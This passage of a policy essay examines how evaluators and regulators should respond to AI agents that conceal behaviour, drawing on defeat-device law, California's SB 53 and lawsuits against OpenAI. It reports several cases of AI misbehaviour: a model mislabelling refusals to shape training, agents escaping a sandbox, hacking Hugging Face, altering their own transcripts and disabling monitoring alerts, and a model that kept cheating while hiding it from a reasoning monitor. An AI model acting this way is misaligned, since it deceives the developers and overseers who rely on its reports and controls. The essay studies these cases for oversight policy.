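Maffia and colleagues had the same difficulty with Windows programs that read the mouse pointer's position, and their solution would work here too. They gave programs true information in one run and false information in another, and checked whether the programs behaved differently. An evaluator could similarly keep the task the same but let an agent find signs of a live system in some runs and signs of a test in others. If the agent conceals more when it finds signs of a live system, the probing is evidence of evasion. If it behaves the same way in both, the probing was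 probably routine. Probing alone is therefore weak evidence of evasion, though it justifies running another test.

Aonzo and colleagues also suggest limiting what agents can probe and requiring approval for high-impact actions. These measures don't depend on knowing why an agent probes, but tight limits could prevent an honest agent from diagnosing a fault.

### What an evaluator should report

A single "scheming rate" omits most of what a reader needs to judge intent. Evaluators should report what the agent did, who it hid this from, what it stood to gain and which explanations the test ruled out. The mislabelling experiment provides enough detail to report all four for Mythos Preview.

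| What to state | Mythos Preview as a judge |
|---|---|
| The act | It labelled refusals "compliant" in 85.6% of 90 calls |
| The audience it was hidden from | Developers who rely on the labels to train models |
| The gain | Future models would keep refusing; wrong labels fell to 16.7% when the consequence was reversed |
| The explanations ruled out | Error unrelated to the consequence, as the main cause; a request for confidentiality, since there was none |

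A test report could use METR's deception scale to show how much oversight it would take to catch the act, but the scale doesn't show why the agent did it. The report should also give the number of runs, how often the act occurred in each condition, and the share of verdicts that were unknown.

The evaluator should also list the explanations that remain. Mythos Preview may have suspected a test, and its wrong labels nearly disappeared once it could decline, which suggests that the forced choice contributed a great deal. For each explanation, the evaluator should describe a condition that would test it, such as the same labelling task inside a real training pipeline, with people checking the labels before anyone uses them.

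## What should concealment trigger under regulation?

An evaluator can report that the tests left more than one explanation open, but a regulator still has to decide what to do, often before anyone knows why the product or agent was hiding something. A rule can use concealment in five ways, and each leads to different mistakes.

| Role of concealment | Who gets caught by mistake | What slips through |
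|---|---|---|
| Part of a definition | Honest products that use the same technique, as defenders complained about Wassenaar's "intrusion software" | Harmful products that work in the open |
| Evidence of intent | Few people, if the court weighs everything else too | Sellers who never write down what they want |
| Rebuttable presumption | Honest makers who can't afford to explain themselves, or can't do so without revealing a secret | Dishonest makers with a plausible story |
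| Offence in itself | People with a good reason to hide, such as someone recording abuse | Harm done without hiding |
| Reporting trigger | Developers whose incident turns out to be harmless | Incidents that nobody notices, or that the definition leaves out |

A regulator can require an incident report on much weaker evidence than a conviction should need. A needless report may take a few days of a developer's staff time, while a wrongful conviction can put someone in prison for years.

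### How sure a regulator needs to be

Suppose that a product is harmful with probability $p$. Acting against it has a cost $C_F$ if it is harmless (a false alarm), and leaving it alone has a cost $C_M$ if it is harmful (a miss). The expected cost of acting is $(1-p)C_F$, and the expected cost of doing nothing is $p\,C_M$. Acting is cheaper when

$$p>\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}$$

The table applies this rule to three actions, using invented costs. The last column shows how strong the evidence must be if 1% of all products are harmful.

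| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Act if the probability of harm exceeds | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | 1 | 50 | 2% | 2 |
| Ban the product | 100 | 100 | 50% | 99 |
| Imprison the maker | 900 | 100 | 90% | 891 |

Failing to demand an explanation forgoes less protection than failing to ban, because some dishonest makers would lie convincingly. Even so, a demand needs about a fiftieth of the evidence that a ban does. The best measured likelihood ratio for Windows programs that evade analysis was 4.8, which raises a 1% base rate to 4.6%. Under this weighing of errors, that would be enough to justify asking the maker for an explanation but far too little to justify a ban.

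The maker's answer is also evidence. If 80% of dishonest makers and 10% of honest ones fail to give an explanation that checks out, a failure has a likelihood ratio of 8. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, combining this with the earlier likelihood ratio of 4.8 raises the probability of harm to about 28%. That might justify an inspection, but still not a ban.

When a regulator applies the formula to a ban, the harm from a miss should include only what the ban would prevent beyond a less burdensome measure, such as an inspection or closer monitoring. Otherwise, if a miss might kill thousands of people, almost any suspicion would seem to justify a ban, even though the lesser measure may prevent most of the same harm. The extra harm that only a ban would prevent may still be large, but the regulator has to argue that it is.

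### Defeat devices

Car regulators solved part of this problem by not asking about intent. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) starts with any element of a car's design that senses something, such as temperature or speed, in order to adjust the emission controls. Such an element is a "defeat device" if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can expect to meet in normal use. There are four exceptions:

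- The official emissions test substantially includes those conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The vehicle is an emergency vehicle that might otherwise lose power.

Manufacturers have to disclose these design elements when they apply for approval and justify any that weaken the controls. This works like a demand for an explanation, except that every manufacturer has to answer it before selling a car. The agency can compare the answer with the car's behaviour without finding out what an engineer was thinking. (The law is slightly softer on people who sell parts for bypassing emission controls, since it asks whether they knew or should have known what the parts were for.)

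The EU's 2007 emissions regulation defines defeat devices in much the same way and has similar exceptions. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that software which recognised the approval test was a defeat device, and that slowing engine wear didn't justify it. In 2022 it added that carmakers can't use the engine-protection exception for a device that would have to operate for most of the year, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

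Volkswagen's software detected when a car was being tested. According to the EPA's notice of violation in September 2015, it tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On a test bench, the wheels turn but nobody steers. When the software recognised this pattern, it ran the full emission controls. On the road, it let the car emit up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

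The EPA could establish that the cars broke the rules without proving intent, but prosecutors had to prove intent for fraud, and the software's test recognition helped them do so. Software that protects an engine has to respond to the engine's condition, but there is no obvious reason for it to detect a laboratory test, so honest manufacturers would almost never hide behavior this way. According to the statement of facts that Volkswagen agreed to, staff suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and wearing out parts. They refined the test recognition to use the steering angle, and told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve the cars. They also gave California's regulators false explanations for the high readings, and some destroyed documents as the investigation advanced. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and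 importing goods by means of false statements, and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

German courts later distinguished the two kinds of software. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice held that Volkswagen had intentionally and immorally harmed a buyer by selling a car with test recognition. In 2021 it refused to infer the same from a "thermal window", which weakens emissions controls outside a range of temperatures, because this software worked the same way on the test bench as on the road. Buyers of these cars needed further evidence of bad intent. In 2023, after another ruling from the EU's court, the German judges decided that negligence was enough for a smaller award of 5–15% of the purchase price. An objective rule thus covered both devices, while hidden test recognition helped buyers prove something worse than negligence.

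A rule like this would suit built-in concealment in AI products. It could prohibit any feature that detects a safety test and weakens safeguards outside it, unless the developer has declared and justified the feature. Learned concealment is harder to regulate. A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test even though nobody designed it to, so a rule about an "element of design" might not apply, and a developer can't declare behaviour it hasn't found. A rule about effects would need an agreed way to measure them. Inspectors can attach a portable analyser to a car's exhaust, but there is no equally simple way to measure how an AI model behaves in ordinary use.

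### California's reporting rule

California's SB 53 requires developers to report when a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" to subvert their controls or monitoring. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and this is the only one that doesn't require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It must also involve one of three circumstances, two of which are a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control.

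The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators narrowed the bill by dropping independent audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm. They did not require actual harm for deception to count as an incident, presumably because a warning is more useful before the harm.

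The Hugging Face attack was the first big public test of California's AI law. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said in July that the law did not require the attack to be reported. It described the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That list of incidents omits the law's deception category. The claim about evaluations needs more argument than it received, because the exclusion applies only to deception in tests designed to elicit "this behavior".

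The behaviour in question is most naturally read as deceiving the developer, which the sentence has just described. ExploitGym tests hacking, and nobody designed it to find out whether agents would falsify their own transcripts, so on this reading the exclusion doesn't apply. OpenAI could reply that hacking consists largely of tricking a system's controls, and that it had switched off safeguards to see how far the agents could go. But that argument would exempt almost any deception during a security test, even if the model deceived the people running the test.

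The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is a better argument against a duty to report. The altered transcripts that investigators found contained only small, obvious tests. The break-in at Hugging Face was far more dangerous, but the agents aimed very little of their deception during it at OpenAI. So the acts that most deceived the developer were not the most dangerous ones. A lawyer could answer that the attack must be judged as a whole, because it followed an escape from the developer's control and grew out of an effort to fool its scorer. I expect reasonable judges would disagree about this.

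State officials sided with OpenAI. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. But he spoke before the evidence of altered transcripts came out on 26 August, and those are the public facts that best fit the deception category. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether this incident was reportable.

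The words "to subvert" are also difficult to apply because they seem to refer to the model's purpose. A functional test could make them workable by checking whether the model would have acted the same way if nobody had been monitoring it. But a developer with 15 days to report may not have time to run that test. It would be simpler to require a report whenever a model's false or hidden action made the developer's monitoring less effective, and to investigate the reason later.

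Some later events fit the category better. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations wouldn't obviously cover agents doing ordinary internal work. It would still matter whether the agents used deception and whether the risk of a catastrophe rose materially.

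### Closing the gaps

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would have covered the Hugging Face attack but not the altered transcripts or the break-in at OpenAI's own research cluster, which involved no third party. OpenAI separately proposed stronger protection against models that circumvent internal controls. The third-party proposal is easier to apply than the deception category, but the state would get involved later, once a model had already become a danger to outsiders.

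Developers might also exploit the exclusion for evaluations. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law while defeating its aim. One of their examples is Japan's use of a scientific exemption from whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. A developer could similarly describe a broad programme of internal work as a test for deception, so that any deception in it would be exempt.

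The rules on defeat devices suggest a remedy. A developer could claim the exclusion only if, before the test began, it had written down the behaviour the test was meant to elicit and the test's boundaries. An agent that deceived its developer in some other way, or outside those boundaries, would trigger a report. This would add very little work, because competent evaluators write such a plan anyway.

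Even a perfect trigger would tell the public little, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law and the emergency office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in January 2027. Confidentiality probably makes developers more candid. The public can also file reports through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but will rarely see what happens inside a laboratory. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules and argues that California must still ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One assembly member said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

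### New York and the EU

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts three states with incident-reporting laws for frontier models: California, New York and Illinois. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have covered a model that autonomously did something its user hadn't requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It didn't mention deception, and the Hugging Face attack would easily have met the condition of unrequested autonomous behavior, whatever the agents were hiding. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, SB 53. The amended Act largely follows SB 53's definitions, so it inherits their ambiguities, but it gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. It takes effect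 in January 2027.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats deception mainly as a problem for testing. Signatories whose models pose systemic risks must use evaluation methods that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its evaluators, for instance by deliberately doing badly. They must also consider a model's ability to evade human oversight when they assess the risk of losing control of it. Whether they must report an incident depends on what happened, such as a death, serious damage or a serious cybersecurity breach, and deadlines range from two to 15 days.

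The break-in at Hugging Face looks reportable under the Code as a security breach, provided that the duty extends to models in internal testing, but the altered transcripts alone probably aren't. The Code's approach avoids arguments about what a model was trying to do, but a regulator may not hear about a model that has learned to deceive its developer until it causes harm. California's approach is better on this point because deception is an early warning of that harm.

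### The attorneys general

Since SB 53 produced no report, state lawyers turned to older laws. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report misconduct, and stop the tests that led to the attack until it can show that it can run them safely. The demand to preserve records imposes little burden and needs hardly any evidence of wrongdoing to justify it. Stopping the tests is closer to a ban, although OpenAI could lift it by providing the required proof. On 24 August, Alabama followed with a subpoena under consumer-protection law, announced in its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

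California sued on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public-nuisance law, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The agents' tendency to deceive matters here as a known hazard, so the state doesn't have to prove what any agent intended.

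The complaint also accuses OpenAI itself of concealment. OpenAI allegedly told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. On its own, this gap is weak evidence of a cover-up, because the other incidents may have been trivial, no law clearly required OpenAI to publish them, and the state learned the total from the company. The allegation that OpenAI promised strict oversight while ignoring signs of escape is more serious, because customers and the public may have relied on that promise. California also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to Boone, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it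 has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted one violation per incident, the combined penalty for 80 incidents would be $400,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count differently, for example by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants orders making the company change its practices and surrender profits, which are likely to matter more.

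### Judging AI by objective standards

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin made the general case for this approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). Many laws make liability depend on a state of mind. Today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do, so a company could escape such laws by letting a program do what an employee used to do. Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law to hold AI programs, and in practice the people who design, deploy and use them, to objective standards. A court might ask whether a company took reasonable care, make it strictly liable, or presume that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

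Ayres and Balkin add that intent requirements often exist to protect human freedom. American defamation law, for example, makes it hard for public figures to sue so that people aren't afraid to discuss public affairs. A program has no such freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence. They compare a program that defames someone to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist.

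A reasonable-care standard is especially useful for concealment because a court could hold a developer responsible for an agent that falsified records without first deciding whether the agent "meant" to. But reasonable care is hard to define when the technology changes every few months and there is no settled practice. A court might adopt whatever the large companies already do, or demand precautions that only those companies can afford. Strict liability avoids the question of care but could make small developers pay for harm they could not have foreseen.

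A philosopher might also object that some agents do have intentions in a functional sense, since their choices depend on an outcome in ways researchers can test. This doesn't weaken the proposal much, because evidence that an agent hides things to escape oversight would still be useful under an objective standard. It makes future harm more foreseeable and suggests which precautions might fail. The evidence would help establish what the developer should have done rather than whether the agent is guilty.

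More importantly, human intent still matters. An objective standard could make Volkswagen pay for its cars' emissions, but it wouldn't distinguish a company that planned a fraud from one whose software was badly designed. People generally want the law to punish the first more severely. Ayres and Balkin's argument is about programs' lack of intentions, so prosecutors can still prove what the people behind a program intended.

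### Side effects

Any rule that penalises hiding will discourage some people who hide for good reasons. In the worked example with a 1% base rate, fining every program that hides would penalise about 12 honest makers for each dishonest one. A large company can pay a lawyer to explain its copy protection, but a volunteer who maintains a privacy tool may withdraw it. Exceptions for good purposes would help, but they would make the rule depend on intent again. A duty to give notice, like the one for monitoring apps, does less damage because it protects the person being watched and doesn't affect tools that hide their own user. Identity checks like Tile's also let honest people keep hiding, but require them to give up some privacy.

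Penalties can also make concealment harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A developer required to report every visible sign of deception has a reason to train those signs away, and may not find out whether the model still deceives. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to record what they trained against and to keep a set of tests that they never use in training.

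The last danger is that developers will stop looking for incidents. SB 53 gives them 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a developer with poor monitoring has less to report than a careful one. Disclosure can also hurt the developer. METR drew nearly half of its catalogue of misbehaving agents from Anthropic's detailed system cards, and California's complaint relies heavily on what OpenAI admitted. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will find out about an incident it keeps quiet, the expected penalty under SB 53 is at most $100,000, because the maximum is $1 million. Answering subpoenas from several states could easily cost more.

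It would help to raise penalties for companies that fail to report violations and lower them for those that do. The EPA already reduces penalties for many companies that find their own violations through regular audits, report them within 21 days and correct them, unless the violation caused serious harm. An AI regulator could offer similar terms to developers that promptly report a model's deception and keep the complete logs. It would also have to require a minimum level of monitoring and let outside inspectors check it, because lower penalties for reporting have no effect on a company that deliberately avoids detecting deception.
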